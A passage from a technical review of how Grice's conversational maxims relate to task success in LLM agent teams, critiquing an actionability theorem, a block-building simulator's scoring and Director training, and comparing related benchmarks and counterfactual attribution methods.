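The simulated listeners believed everything they heard, and real ones may not. But human speakers also seem willing to give up some truth for usefulness. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with a game in which truth and usefulness could conflict. When they did, participants traded one off against the other by degrees, without giving either absolute priority.

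### What makes an utterance actionable

A partner can act on an utterance that is not an instruction. In one transcript of the human card game, a player who already held the three, four and six of hearts wrote "there is a 5h in the very top left corner", and the other player fetched it. Players can hold only three cards, so the speaker could not have picked it up without dropping a useful one. Lamm and Eric (2017), in *The Pragmatics of Indirect Commands in Collaborative Discourse*, collected 94 such statements and trained classifiers to predict whether the hearer would act on them. The best classifier used only whether the speaker's hand was full of useful cards while the hearer's was not. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 82.3, compared with 58.9 for a classifier that used pairs of words from the conversation. The test set had only about 19 statements, so the size of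 the gap is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to blocks. Only the Builder can move them, so "there's a green block at the bottom" works as a request to put one there.

VanderHoeven and colleagues likewise treat what a Director says as a set of claims about the target. They call an utterance actionable if a partner can act on it in a way that is consistent with the speaker's private information. It is not enough that the Builder can do something in response. Their definitions, with simpler letters, are:

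- **Private information (D):** the facts that follow from what the Director sees of the target.
- **Current world (W):** the facts that are true of the board now.
- **Content (U):** the facts that the utterance conveys. If it has several readings, U contains the facts from all of them.
- **Remaining gap (R):** the facts in D that are not yet true of the board.

Their Theorem 1 sets two conditions for a fully actionable utterance:

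1. **Admissibility:** every fact in U is in D, and at least one fact in U is not in W.
2. **Full recoverability:** |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ R| = 1.

The bars mean "the number of facts in". The numerator counts the facts the Director stated that are true of their view. The denominator counts all the facts the Director stated and those still to be conveyed.

The maxims take the same form. An utterance satisfies Quality if everything in U is in D, and Relation if U contains something not in W. Quantity requires U to contain all of R (no omission) and nothing outside D (no padding). Manner requires a single reading. The theorem is that, in tasks with partial information, an utterance is fully actionable if and only if it satisfies all four maxims.

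VanderHoeven and colleagues tie recoverability to the listener's capacity, κ, which represents how much inference the listener can do. It resembles the number of steps of "what would the speaker have said?" reasoning in RSA. A Builder with low capacity may recover only part of what a rambling message conveys. Their first corollary states that a listener with greater capacity recovers more, and in the limit recovers the full content. Capacity does not affect admissibility, however. If a Director describes a block that is not in the target, a better listener understands the mistaken description more clearly but can still make a correct move only by luck.

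Suppose four of the nine positions on a Director's wall are already right. If we count each block's colour, size and place together as one fact, the Director has five facts left to convey.

| What the Director says | Said and true of the view | Said or still to convey | Recoverability | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new true fact | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | Yes |
| One new true fact and one false one | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | No |
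| Four new true facts and one false one | 4 | 6 | 2/3 | No |
| One new true fact and the four already built | 5 | 9 | 5/9 | Yes |
| All five new facts | 5 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

### Testing the theorem against its definitions

Under the theorem, breaches of Quality and Relation are supposed to violate admissibility, and breaches of Quantity and Manner are supposed to violate recoverability. But VanderHoeven and colleagues define padding as saying something outside D, which already violates admissibility, so "no padding" and Quality are the same requirement in their notation. Ambiguity also violates admissibility whenever one of the readings is wrong, because U contains the facts from every reading. For example, if a Director says "put the green one next to the red one" when "the red one" could mean either of two blocks and only one is right, the statement is inadmissible.

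The theorem's verbal statement is looser than its formula, requiring only at least one fact that is both new and true of the speaker's view. Under this version, the message with one true and one false fact is admissible and scores 1/6 for recoverability, so the two conditions are distinct. However, the proof in the appendix relies on the rule that a single false claim makes an utterance inadmissible, and that rule would no longer hold.

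A strict reading of admissibility also prevents Directors from giving some of the sizes the Builder needs. A Director who sees only the end of a block can't tell whether it is small or large, yet the Builder has to choose a size to place it. In their experiments, VanderHoeven and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a size as accurate if it matches how the block appears in the Director's view.

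When an utterance is admissible, everything in U is true of the Director's view, so the recoverability fraction equals 1 exactly when U includes all of R. To score 1, the Director must therefore say everything that remains, which is a strange reading of a maxim against saying more than is needed. On an empty board, the Director must describe all nine positions at once, although the Builder can place only one block per turn. A clear and correct instruction for the next block scores 1/9.

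The fraction can also reward repetition. In the table, adding the four blocks already in place to a one-block instruction raises its score from 1/5 to 5/9. VanderHoeven and colleagues deliberately allow facts already settled, because a speaker may need a landmark, as in "put the green block on top of the red one". This is reasonable, but the formula does not distinguish a landmark from needless repetition of what is already on the board.

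More seriously, Manner is not necessary for an utterance to be fully actionable. Suppose two facts remain, a red block on the left and a red block on the right, and the Director says something that could mean either. U contains both facts, both are in D and neither is on the board, so the utterance is admissible. Its recoverability is 2/2, or 1, so it is fully actionable by the definitions, even though its two readings breach Manner. The proof includes the claim that ambiguity lowers this fraction whenever some reading falls outside D, but it does not cover the case where every reading is true.

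So an utterance that satisfies all four maxims is fully actionable, which is one direction of the theorem. The converse holds only in part, because full actionability guarantees Quality, Relation and Quantity but not Manner. That part is true mostly by definition. Quality and Relation are almost identical to the two halves of admissibility, and Quantity is what remains of recoverability once Quality holds. In the DialogBot experiment, by contrast, the maxims appeared nowhere in the agents' instructions, and the agents could have kept lying if lying had helped them.

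This definition is still valuable because it makes explicit that a Director's truthfulness depends on their own view and that relevance depends on the current board. But it can't provide independent evidence that people or LLMs who follow the maxims will get more done, because the theorem contains no account of the Builder's moves.

### The running remainder and the capable listener

The appendix has two replies to the complaint about step-by-step instructions. One is a running remainder. Since Directors rarely say everything at once, VanderHoeven and colleagues subtract whatever the earlier turns have already conveyed:

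remainder = D − facts already on the board − facts already said

If the Director in the example gives one new fact per turn, the five instructions now score 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Only the last is fully recoverable, although all five were equally good. The original gap gives the same scores if the Builder carries out each instruction correctly, because the board then changes at the same rate as the list of things said.

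The two versions differ when the Builder ignores or misunderstands something. Suppose the Builder does not place the first block. On the next turn, repeating the instruction scores 1/5 and moving on to a new block scores 1/4, even if the new block cannot stand without the first. Once the Director has said everything, the remainder is empty and every later admissible utterance scores 1. A Director could therefore describe the whole wall on the first turn and score 1 for almost any true utterance afterwards.

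The other reply is that recoverability comes in degrees. A score below 1 does not mean the utterance failed, because a capable listener may still extract the useful part. This answers the objection that the theorem implies that every ordinary instruction fails, but it does not make the scores informative. A clean instruction for one block scores 1/5, while a message with four correct blocks and one wrong one scores 2/3. Admissibility separates these two cases, but it is a yes-or-no test, so the message with the error still gets the higher graded score.

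Listener capacity doesn't fix the fraction either, because κ does not appear in it. The corollary also implies, oddly, that a listener of unlimited capacity recovers all of U, which includes the facts from every reading, including the wrong ones. VanderHoeven and colleagues clearly mean something else, since elsewhere in the appendix the capable listener isolates the accurate part and discards the rest. That is a sensible picture of a good Builder, but it requires a separate definition of the speaker's intended meaning.

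An example that VanderHoeven and colleagues give from the human recordings suggests a better formula. A Director tells the Builder that the long block is yellow, which is accurate and new but leaves open the colour of the block at the bottom. The Builder asks, another Director answers that it is green, and the Builder then lifts a red block out of the way. VanderHoeven and colleagues count this as full recoverability, although the Directors had surely not described everything that remained on their walls. Their test seems to be whether the Builder had enough information for the next action. If R contained only the facts needed for that action, a good one-block instruction would score 1, and an instruction with one true and one false fact would score 1/2. Someone would have to decide which action should come next, but the simulator already makes a similar choice when it lists oracle moves.

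### The same claim in bits

The appendix also restates the theorem in terms of uncertainty. In this version, an utterance is actionable if it changes the listener's beliefs about the world and reduces their uncertainty about the goal. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and it equals log₂ n bits for n equally likely goals. According to the restated theorem, breaching any maxim violates one of the two requirements.

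A Builder who considers eight goals equally likely has 3 bits of uncertainty. If the Director says something that fits two of those goals equally well, the utterance is ambiguous and breaches Manner, but it leaves the Builder with only 1 bit. It is actionable because it changes the Builder's beliefs and reduces the uncertainty. An utterance that omits information can also be actionable. If the Director gives only a colour, and four of the eight goals have a block of that colour in the right place, uncertainty falls to 2 bits.

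The proof compares the wrong quantities. A listener who is unsure between readings does have at least as much uncertainty, on average, as one who knows which reading is right (1 bit and 0 bits in the example). But the requirement compares the listener's uncertainty after the utterance with the uncertainty before it, which was 3 bits.

False utterances can pass too. The proof assumes that a false utterance has no connection with the Director's view, so the listener learns nothing from it, but a Builder who trusts the Director will believe it anyway. A confident description of the wrong goal reduces this Builder's entropy from 3 bits to 0, the largest reduction possible, because entropy measures how sure the Builder is, not whether the Builder is right.

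*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) discusses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hearer's beliefs before and after an utterance. It has the same weakness, since moving from eight equally likely goals to certainty about one gives 3 bits whichever goal it is. The paper also considers an alternative from relevance theory, which weighs an utterance's effect against the effort of processing it. Here, an utterance's utility is how efficiently it brings the hearer's interpretation into line with what the speaker meant. This measure would penalise misunderstandings, but a Director who was honestly mistaken could still score well.

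VanderHoeven and colleagues concede part of this in a closing remark, where they write that an utterance breaching Quantity or Manner can still reduce entropy but is not guaranteed to. They call Quality and Relation hard constraints and treat Quantity and Manner as closer to a condition of reliability. This position is more plausible than the theorem, and by taking it they give up the claim that a fully actionable utterance must satisfy every maxim.

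A second corollary limits the claim to settings with partial information. If all the agents could see everything and knew the goal, the Builder could plan the moves alone and safely ignore a Director who was irrelevant or unclear. This seems right, and it means that bad instructions may not lower the progress score when the listener does not depend on the speaker.

### Failed moves and wrong moves

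VanderHoeven and colleagues draw a prediction from the two conditions that the simulator can test. An utterance that breaches Quality or Relation gives the Builder no valid target, so more moves should fail. One that breaches Quantity or Manner may have a valid target that is hard to identify, so the Builder should tend to make moves that are legal but wrong.

A move fails in the simulator when it breaks the building rules, for instance by putting a block where nothing supports it. Those rules are not part of the theorem. Suppose that only the red block at the bottom of the earlier red, green and blue column is in place. "Put a small yellow block on the red one" breaches Quality, but the Builder can legally make this wrong move. "Put the small blue block on the top layer" is admissible because it is true of the target but not yet of the board, but the move fails because the middle layer is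 empty.

The prediction fits the maxim of Relation better. A Director whose wall is complete may ask for another block there, but the simulator will reject the move because every column along the wall already has the maximum of three blocks. But if the Director asks the Builder to remove a correct block from the top, the move is legal and undoes part of the structure.

Messages that are only partly false are a further difficulty, because they can still help the group. If a Director describes the green block correctly and then gets the blue one wrong, the message is inadmissible, but the Builder can still make progress by placing the green block and stopping there. VanderHoeven and colleagues write that no way of carrying out an inadmissible utterance can move the group towards the goal. This may be true when everything in the message is false, but it isn't true in this case.

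Breaches of Quality and Relation may produce more failed moves, but that depends on which mistakes the Directors make and which instructions the Builder chooses to follow. The prediction needs evidence from the games.

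## Breached maxims and block-building results

VanderHoeven and colleagues looked for that evidence in games on 20 target structures held out of their training data. Each game lasted 20 turns and started from one of six states. The board was either empty or already had the bottom layer, the bottom two layers, or one of the three Directors' walls in place. On every turn the simulator drew three speakers at random and could draw the same Director more than once. The Builder then followed one of the instructions or asked for clarification.

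The main Builders were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. The older GPT-4o-mini did worse and sometimes spent a whole game placing and removing the same block. The Directors were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini or open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama). None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about how the best systems would perform.

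The researchers gave the Builder one of three prompts. The literal prompt instructed it to read each message at face value and disregard what the Director might have intended. The pragmatic prompt instructed it to infer what it could, pick out the most informative description, and consider whether anything in the dialogue was misleading, off-task or obscure. These checks roughly match the maxims of Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. The baseline prompt gave no advice on interpretation. In half the conditions, the Builder also had the move-exploration tool, which estimates how far each instruction would advance the structure. Each condition covered 40 games, two for each structure.

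### How a turn earns its points

Completion percentage describes the board. To grade single turns, VanderHoeven's group used a score from 0 to 6:

| What happened on the turn | Points |
|---|---|
| The Builder tried an illegal move | 0 |
| The Builder asked for clarification | 1 |
| The Builder made a legal move | 2 |
| The move put the right block in the right position of the target, or removed the right one | +1 |
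| The move was right according to a Director's private view | +1 |
| Every block on the board was correct | +1 (or part of a point if not) |
| An LLM judge found that the turn's instructions agreed on the move | +1 |

Suppose the board has no mistakes and the Builder correctly adds a green block to the left wall. The turn scores 6 if the Directors' instructions agreed. If another Director asked for an equally correct red block on the right wall, the turn presumably scores 5. This penalty is odd because the Directors see different walls and so have different things to ask for. Directors who all agree on a wrong block still earn the point for agreement, and the Builder's legal but wrong move then scores 3.

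The judge that awards this point reads the board, the conversation, and each Director's messages and private reasoning, and tries to work out what the Directors believe. It does not see the target, so it cannot tell whether a shared belief is true. One point in six therefore depends on the kind of judgement that a progress measure is supposed to avoid.

Points for matching the target usually come with points for matching a Director's view. One exception is when the Builder places a small block where a Director sees only the end of a large one, so the block matches the view but not the target.

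When the board contains a mistake, the group gets 1 − 0.5^(p − 1) instead of the full point for a correct board, where p is the number of turns the mistake has lasted. If p is 1 on the turn of the mistake, the group gets 0 on that turn, 0.5 on the next and 0.75 on the one after. The researchers reasonably wanted to avoid punishing later turns for an old error, but the formula also gives a group more credit the longer it leaves the error uncorrected.

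Clarification has the opposite problem. A Builder who answers an ambiguous instruction with a sensible question scores 1, while one who guesses wrong but makes a legal move scores at least 2.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, 23.0% of moves scored between 0 and 1, and 24.7% scored between 5 and 6. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 9.0% and 25.8%. VanderHoeven and colleagues take this as support for their theorem. In their explanation, a more capable Builder recovers more legal moves from poor instructions, but it cannot recover a correct move when the instruction contains none. The numbers fit this explanation, but the top scores also depend on whether the Directors agreed and whether old mistakes were still on the board, and a better Builder can do little to change either within one turn.

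### What the teams built

The researchers also ran games in which nothing was hidden. In some of these, one Builder worked alone with full knowledge of the target. In others, a fully informed team still had to work by talking. The table gives the average gain in completion, in percentage points, with standard errors. (The true average probably lies within two standard errors of the figure.)

| Model | Informed Builder alone | Informed team that must talk |
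|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.4 ± 6.0 | 10.1 ± 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.5 ± 5.8 | 16.1 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.9 ± 5.8 | 12.8 ± 3.8 |

Most games started with part of the structure in place, so a gain of about 63 points brought it to between 92% and 93% completion. So the models can build from a known plan. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model of similar size, did no better than GPT-5.4-mini.

Under partial information, the teams gained between about 0 and 9 points:

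| Builder | Directors | Prompt | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Baseline | 5.8 ± 1.6 | 1.4 ± 1.3 |
| | | Literal | 6.4 ± 1.4 | 2.3 ± 1.5 |
| | | Pragmatic | 8.7 ± 1.6 | −0.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Baseline | 7.9 ± 1.6 | 5.4 ± 1.3 |
| | | Literal | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 4.5 ± 1.3 |
| | | Pragmatic | 8.4 ± 1.7 | 4.7 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Baseline | 6.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |
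| | | Literal | 7.8 ± 1.4 | 3.9 ± 1.3 |
| | | Pragmatic | 8.3 ± 1.6 | 2.5 ± 1.3 |

Most of the shortfall came from having to work through conversation, and little of it from hidden information. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, the gain was about 52 points lower for the informed team than for the informed Builder working alone, and only about 1 point lower still for the best team with partial information. With GPT-5.4-mini, the drops were about 47 and 8 points.

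This result fits poorly with the theorem's second corollary, which says that a Builder who knows the goal can ignore bad instructions and plan alone. If the Builder in the informed team saw the target as the Directors did, it could have gained about 60 points by planning alone. Apparently it kept following instructions instead. A low progress score in this simulator may therefore reflect how LLMs behave in a group conversation, even when no one lacks information.

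As in the training-data games, teams that began with an empty board made most of the progress, and the other teams made almost none or undid correct work.

The tool raised the average in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe it as approximating a pragmatic listener, who works out what the speaker means. But estimating how far a move advances the structure requires information about the target, which the Builder isn't supposed to know. If the tool scores one of three instructions highest, the Builder can pick it without understanding the Directors any better. The results without the tool are a cleaner test of communication under partial information, and the gains in those results were at most 5.4 points.

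The evidence for the pragmatic prompt is weaker. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role and the Builder had the tool, the pragmatic prompt beat the baseline by 2.9 points (p = 0.013). Without the tool, it did worst of the three prompts, and with GPT-4o-mini as the Builder, it made no significant difference. The researchers also tested two rewordings on six structures, one for each starting state. With the tool, the pragmatic prompt did better than the literal prompt in one rewording (6.8 points against 4.5) and worse in the other (4.8 against 9.3). The researchers conclude that the trends hold under rephrasing, which is true of the tool's effect but not of the pragmatic prompt's advantage.

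### Why prompting worked better in another study

A prompt based on Grice's maxims had a much larger effect in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025). In the experiment, a person in a grid world asks a GPT-4 agent for help in reaching a gem behind locked doors. The agent received 55 instructions across 25 grids. Twenty of the instructions were clear, and the others were incomplete, invalid, irrelevant or ambiguous, which the researchers treated as breaches of Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner respectively.

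Both versions of the agent had 14 worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. One version also had definitions of the maxims and had to name any breach before responding. It then either inferred the missing detail or asked a question. In a grid where two red doors blocked the gem, the version with the maxims fetched two keys when asked "Can you pass me the red keys?", while the other version fetched one.

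Task accuracy, the share of the agent's actions that were correct, was 95.27% with the maxims and 74.73% without them, a gain of about 20.5 percentage points, or 27.48% in relative terms. Responses were also shorter with the maxims, averaging 228 characters instead of 401. The agent identified the type of instruction correctly 94.55% of the time, and its errors came from treating some clear instructions as incomplete.

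The difference in accuracy is large, but the first author did the scoring, and Saad and colleagues don't describe a second rater. The task was also easier for the listener. The agent could see the whole grid, so if someone asked for a green key and there was none, it could spot the mistake. The Builder in the block task can't check a Director's claim about the target. Asking for clarification was also often the correct response in the grid world, whereas in the block task it uses one of 20 turns and earns 1 point out of 6. The two results are therefore compatible. Advice to look for breaches helps most when the listener can detect and repair them.

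When Hernandez and Wilson told their puzzle-solving agents how to repair a collaboration that was going wrong, success in the map task rose from 55% to 68%. But with 100 conversations before the change and 50 after it, the difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

### What followed each kind of breach

The prediction drawn from the theorem is that breaches of Quality and Relation should lead to failed moves, and breaches of Quantity and Manner to moves that are legal but wrong. To test this link, VanderHoeven and colleagues had to detect each breach in thousands of messages. The table gives their method and the main result for each maxim. The figures combine five Director models: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and three further-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

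| Maxim | Sign of a breach | GPT-4.1-mini as Builder | GPT-5.4-mini as Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | A Director whose wall is complete gives an instruction anyway | Successful moves: 73.1% without a breach, 48.1% with one | 82.1% without, 65.1% with |
| Quality | An LLM judge finds errors in the block, size or layer described | Correlation of accuracy with turn score: 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Quantity | The message is long for that Director model | Correlation of length with turn score: −0.008 | −0.008 |
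| Manner | The same Director gives two instructions in one turn | Successful removals: 100% without a breach, 98.1% with one | 98.7% without, 98.9% with |

The maxim of Relation has the best support. Successful moves fell when it was breached, as the theorem predicts, and the fall was significant across the five Director models with both Builders (p = 0.031 and p = 0.007). But the size of the fall varied a lot. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, success fell from 80.9% to 78.6% with GPT-5.4-mini as the Director, and from 78.5% to 29.6% with one of the trained Qwen models.

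The category also seems to contain several kinds of instruction. The simulator rejects any block added to a complete wall, yet 74.1% of placements after a breach succeeded with one Builder and 71.1% with the other. Those blocks must have gone elsewhere, perhaps because the Builder misread the instruction or the Director asked for a block outside its own wall. A program that checked the cell named in each instruction could separate these cases.

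Success here means only that the move was legal. After a breach, 39.4% of removals succeeded with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder and 54.2% with GPT-5.4-mini. If these successful removals took blocks from the complete wall, they undid correct work, so the fall in the success rate may understate the harm.

For Quality, the judge checked whether each message correctly identified at least one block in the Director's view, gave the size as it appeared in that view, and gave the right layer, allowing for what was already on the board. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of checks a message passed, from zero to three, and the turn score. Both correlations are significant (p < 0.001) but tiny. Squaring them suggests that accuracy accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in the ranks.

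The relationship was clearer for the worst messages. Having no correct answers correlated with the turn score at −0.103 for one Builder and −0.121 for the other, while having all three correct correlated at only 0.038 for both. An accurate message does not guarantee a good turn, since the Builder may follow someone else or misplace the block.

This is also a lenient test of Quality. A message that describes one block correctly and three wrongly can pass the first question, although the theorem requires every stated fact to be true of the Director's view. The turn score also puts failed moves and wrong moves on a single scale, so the correlation cannot show whether inaccurate descriptions mainly cause failed moves, as the theorem predicts. It supports only the weaker claim that inaccurate descriptions go with slightly worse turns.

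The judge adds uncertainty. VanderHoeven's group ran it only once on each message to save money. Repeated runs on a sample of ten games gave nearly identical results, but this consistency doesn't show that the judge is right. On the same sample, one of the trained Qwen models scored 0.896 for naming the right layer with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.489 with GPT-5.4-mini.

Quantity has hardly been tested, because message length is a poor measure of it. A short message can contain everything the Builder needs, including the layer, which a longer one might omit. Length had almost no correlation with the turn score. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, longer messages were associated with slightly fewer failed moves (a correlation of −0.074), the opposite of what one would expect if the extra length were harmful padding.

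The comparison also treats messages of very different lengths as equal, because the researchers scaled length separately for each Director model, from its shortest message to its longest. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, the longest message from GPT-5.4-mini had 41 words and the longest from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B had 601, yet both count as 1 on the scale. The researchers also tried counting colour words, assuming that a message about one move shouldn't need many, but mentioning a landmark adds a colour word too.

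VanderHoeven and colleagues accept that a message can be too brief in ways that its length doesn't capture, and suggest that there is an ideal amount of information between omission and padding. A correlation near zero doesn't show this, though it may well be right. A better test would compare the facts in each message with the facts the Builder needed for the next move, although extracting those facts reliably from the text would be hard.

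The test of Manner has a more basic problem. It counts a breach when the same Director speaks twice in a turn, but the simulator chooses the speakers. If it draws each of the three speakers from all three Directors with equal chances, at least one Director will speak twice in 21 of every 27 turns, or 78%. A Director can also give two clear instructions in a turn, or a single ambiguous one, so the measure has little to do with the ambiguity that the theorem describes.

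Removals succeeded nearly every time with or without this kind of breach, which leaves almost no room for a difference. The near-perfect rate is puzzling because, in the Relation comparison, only 52.1% of removals without a breach succeeded with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder. The two comparisons presumably cover different sets of moves. Another comparison, apparently of turn scores, is less affected by a ceiling. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, the average was 4.67 ± 0.12 without a breach and 4.47 ± 0.15 with one. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was 4.45 ± 0.12 and 4.50 ± 0.12. Chance could easily produce either difference. Speaking twice therefore seems to do little harm, but the effect of genuinely ambiguous instructions remains unknown.

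### Training Directors on instructions that Builders followed

If useful instructions are the cooperative ones, training a Director to produce more of them should improve both its communication and the block building. VanderHoeven and colleagues tried this with 6,201 examples from 200 games in which GPT-4.1-mini played every role. Each example paired the instruction that the Builder had followed with another from the same turn. To identify the followed instruction, they looked for a Director's name in the Builder's description of its move. If that wasn't enough, they compared the colours, sizes and positions mentioned, and broke ties by similarity in meaning.

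This supplies useful examples without human annotators, but it treats every instruction the Builder passed over as inferior. The Builder can make only one move per turn, so if two Directors correctly describe blocks on different walls, one of their instructions is still treated as inferior. The Builder also had the exploration tool, so it often preferred the instruction with the highest estimated progress on that turn, which again puts necessary removals at a disadvantage.

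The researchers trained the Directors in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate the instructions the Builder had followed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made those instructions more likely relative to the alternatives, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) did the same with a stronger pull towards the starting model. Both preference methods started from the fine-tuned Directors.

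Training made Qwen3.5-9B's descriptions much more accurate, as measured by the Quality judge. On the sample of ten games, the average score over the three questions rose from 0.565 to 0.846 after fine-tuning, 0.880 after DPO and 0.955 after IPO. Scores were lower with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, but they also rose clearly, from 0.540 before training to between 0.751 and 0.789 after it.

The buildings improved much less. With GPT-5.4-mini as the Builder, the effects of training on completion were usually within the standard error. They were larger with GPT-4.1-mini, but fine-tuning often made the results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that it taught the Directors to give safe instructions that sounded usable but had little to do with the board. DPO recovered the loss when the Builder had the literal prompt or, especially, the pragmatic one. Some of this may come from familiarity, since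 GPT-4.1-mini wrote the training examples and the Directors were learning to sound like it. Llama trained with IPO did particularly badly, because its teams seemed to keep placing and removing the same few blocks.

These results are some evidence that a Director can learn from what a Builder acts on. They are weaker evidence that such training makes a Director more cooperative in the sense of advancing the task, because accuracy rose far more than completion did. A good description advances the task only if the Builder chooses it, understands it and puts the block in the right place.

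VanderHoeven and colleagues decided against letting the Directors play and rewarding them directly for progress, partly because the models would have had to play new games throughout training. They also lacked a suitable reward. The turn score and the change in overall progress are available only after several Directors have spoken and the Builder has perhaps explored their suggestions, so neither shows which message was responsible. Pairs of instructions from the same turn at least distinguish one message from another.

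They leave to future work a "dense" reward (one that scores every utterance) that would accurately reflect Gricean cooperativity. This is a significant gap in the case for measuring cooperativity by task progress, because the maxims apply to what each speaker says, while their experiments measure how far a whole team moved towards the target.

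## How much a single utterance contributed

In Nath and colleagues' theory of the block task, a good Director maximises its marginal contribution, which means telling the Builder what it still needs to know and hasn't heard from the other Directors. Their formula includes a number for the progress attributable to each Director's utterance. There are at least five ways to get this number, but most don't measure contribution in the strict sense, which is the difference an utterance makes to task progress compared with a stated alternative.

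Suppose the Builder has one position to fill and assigns probability 1/2 to the block there being red, 1/4 to green and 1/4 to blue. Its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. If contribution means **reduction in uncertainty**, "It's red" and "It's green" both score 1.5 bits, because either one leaves no uncertainty. "It isn't green" scores about 0.6 bits.

The **value of information** is the expected gain from making a better decision. Suppose a correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the Builder places red if it gets no message. "It's red" and "It isn't green" are then worth nothing, because the Builder would place red anyway. "It's green" is worth 1. Averaged over the possible colours, being told the right one is worth 0.5. The philosopher of language Robert van Rooij applied this idea to questions and assertions. Researchers who study decentralised decision problems, such as the search for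 the ace of spades, use a related measure called the value of communication, which is the team's expected reward with a message minus its expected reward without it, less any penalty for sending it. In the block game, a clarifying question uses one of 20 turns, so the Builder should ask only if the answer will improve its later moves by more than a turn is worth.

Both scores depend on an estimate of what the Builder believes, and the value of information also assumes that the Builder makes the best use of what it hears. They therefore measure what a message should be worth. **Next-move progress** measures the actual change on the board after the Builder acts, but several messages precede each move, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The simulator's exploration tool partly addresses this by also scoring instructions that the Builder ignores, but it looks only one move ahead.

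Researchers measure **association** by comparing games that contain a certain kind of utterance with games that don't. They measure the **counterfactual difference** by removing or replacing an utterance, letting the agents play on, and comparing the result with what happens after the original utterance.

| Notion | What the researcher compares | What a positive score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in uncertainty | The Builder's beliefs before and after the message | The Builder became surer |
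| Value of information | The best move given the message and the move the Builder would have made anyway | The message should help a Builder who reasons well |
| Next-move progress | The board before and after the next move | The board improved after the message |
| Association | Games with and without this kind of message | Such messages and good results tend to occur together |
| Counterfactual difference | Reruns with the message and reruns with an alternative | The message improved the result, on average, for these agents |

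### Why association misleads

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of LLM agents in a simulated flat, where they must find two to seven objects and put them in the right places. In parallel tasks every agent can enter every room, while in sequential tasks each agent has its own rooms and must hand objects to a partner. A team succeeds if it delivers every object, and its completion rate is the share of objects it delivers.

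The researchers used keyword rules to find kinds of behaviour in the messages and actions. One was correction, such as an agent noticing that its partner has picked up the milk instead of the juice. Corrections were associated with lower success but higher completion. The table also shows the differences among episodes in which an agent picked up an object the task didn't need, which the researchers call a wrong grab. All figures are percentage points.

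| Episodes with a correction minus episodes without | Parallel: success | Parallel: completion | Sequential: success | Sequential: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | −6.7 | +1.6 | −11.3 | +7.7 |
| Episodes with a wrong grab | −5.1 | +1.3 | +5.8 | +13.8 |
| The same, adjusted for the number of wrong grabs | +2.4 | +3.5 | +11.8 | +15.4 |

Corrections look harmful in the first row's success figures because teams mostly make them after something has already gone wrong. Parallel episodes with a correction averaged 3.05 wrong grabs, compared with 1.37 in those without. When Liu and colleagues compared episodes with similar numbers of wrong grabs, all four differences became positive. They conclude that corrections help teams recover, even when it is too late to complete the whole task.

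That is plausible, but the adjusted figures are still associations. An episode ends when the team has delivered everything or run out of steps, so failing teams talk for longer and have more chances to correct something. This would make corrections look worse than they are. The number of wrong grabs also depends partly on correction, since a team that deals with its first mistake may avoid three more. The adjustment then compares that team with others that made one mistake, rather than with how the same team would have done without the correction. The figures also pool many models, and the better ones may be both more successful and more likely to notice errors. The adjusted effect is not uniform either. In parallel episodes with exactly two wrong grabs, those with a correction had a success rate 6.2 points lower than those without one.

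Task size is another possible confounder. For pairs of agents using Qwen3-VL-32B, success fell from 87.5% with two objects to 61.5% with seven, while completion fell only from 93.8% to 90.1%. If corrections are more common in large tasks, task size would explain some of the gap in success, but not the higher completion.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids these problems by switching communication off. Without messages, pairs of Gemma4-31B agents succeeded in 17.7% of sequential tasks, down from 82.3%, and in 71.9% of parallel tasks, down from 83.3%. So talking helped these teams a great deal, particularly when they had to hand objects over. The experiment can't show which messages helped, because it removed all of them.

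The evidence on the maxim of Relation in the block task has a similar weakness. When a Director with a complete wall gave an instruction anyway, VanderHoeven and colleagues counted a breach only if the Builder followed it. But the Builder was using the exploration tool to pick the most promising instruction. If it picked the irrelevant one, the alternatives may have been poor too, and some of those moves might have failed whatever that Director had said.

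### Replacing one message and playing on

To measure a counterfactual difference, a researcher restores the game to the moment before the message, substitutes something else and lets the agents finish:

contribution = average final progress with the message − average final progress with the alternative

Each average needs several reruns because LLMs do not respond the same way every time. A recorded human conversation cannot be rerun. VanderHoeven and colleagues say they used the simulator for this reason, since no one can tell from the recordings of people building the structures what would have happened if they had talked more cooperatively.

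Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, developed such a method for teams of LLM agents and called it C3. They tested it mainly on a pair that solves mathematics problems, in which one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. Applied to the block game, the method would work as follows:

1. Restore the board and the conversation to the point just before a Director speaks.
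2. Have the same Director write several alternative messages from the same information.
3. Insert each alternative in turn and play the game to the end several times.
4. Average the final scores for each alternative, then subtract the average for the other alternatives.

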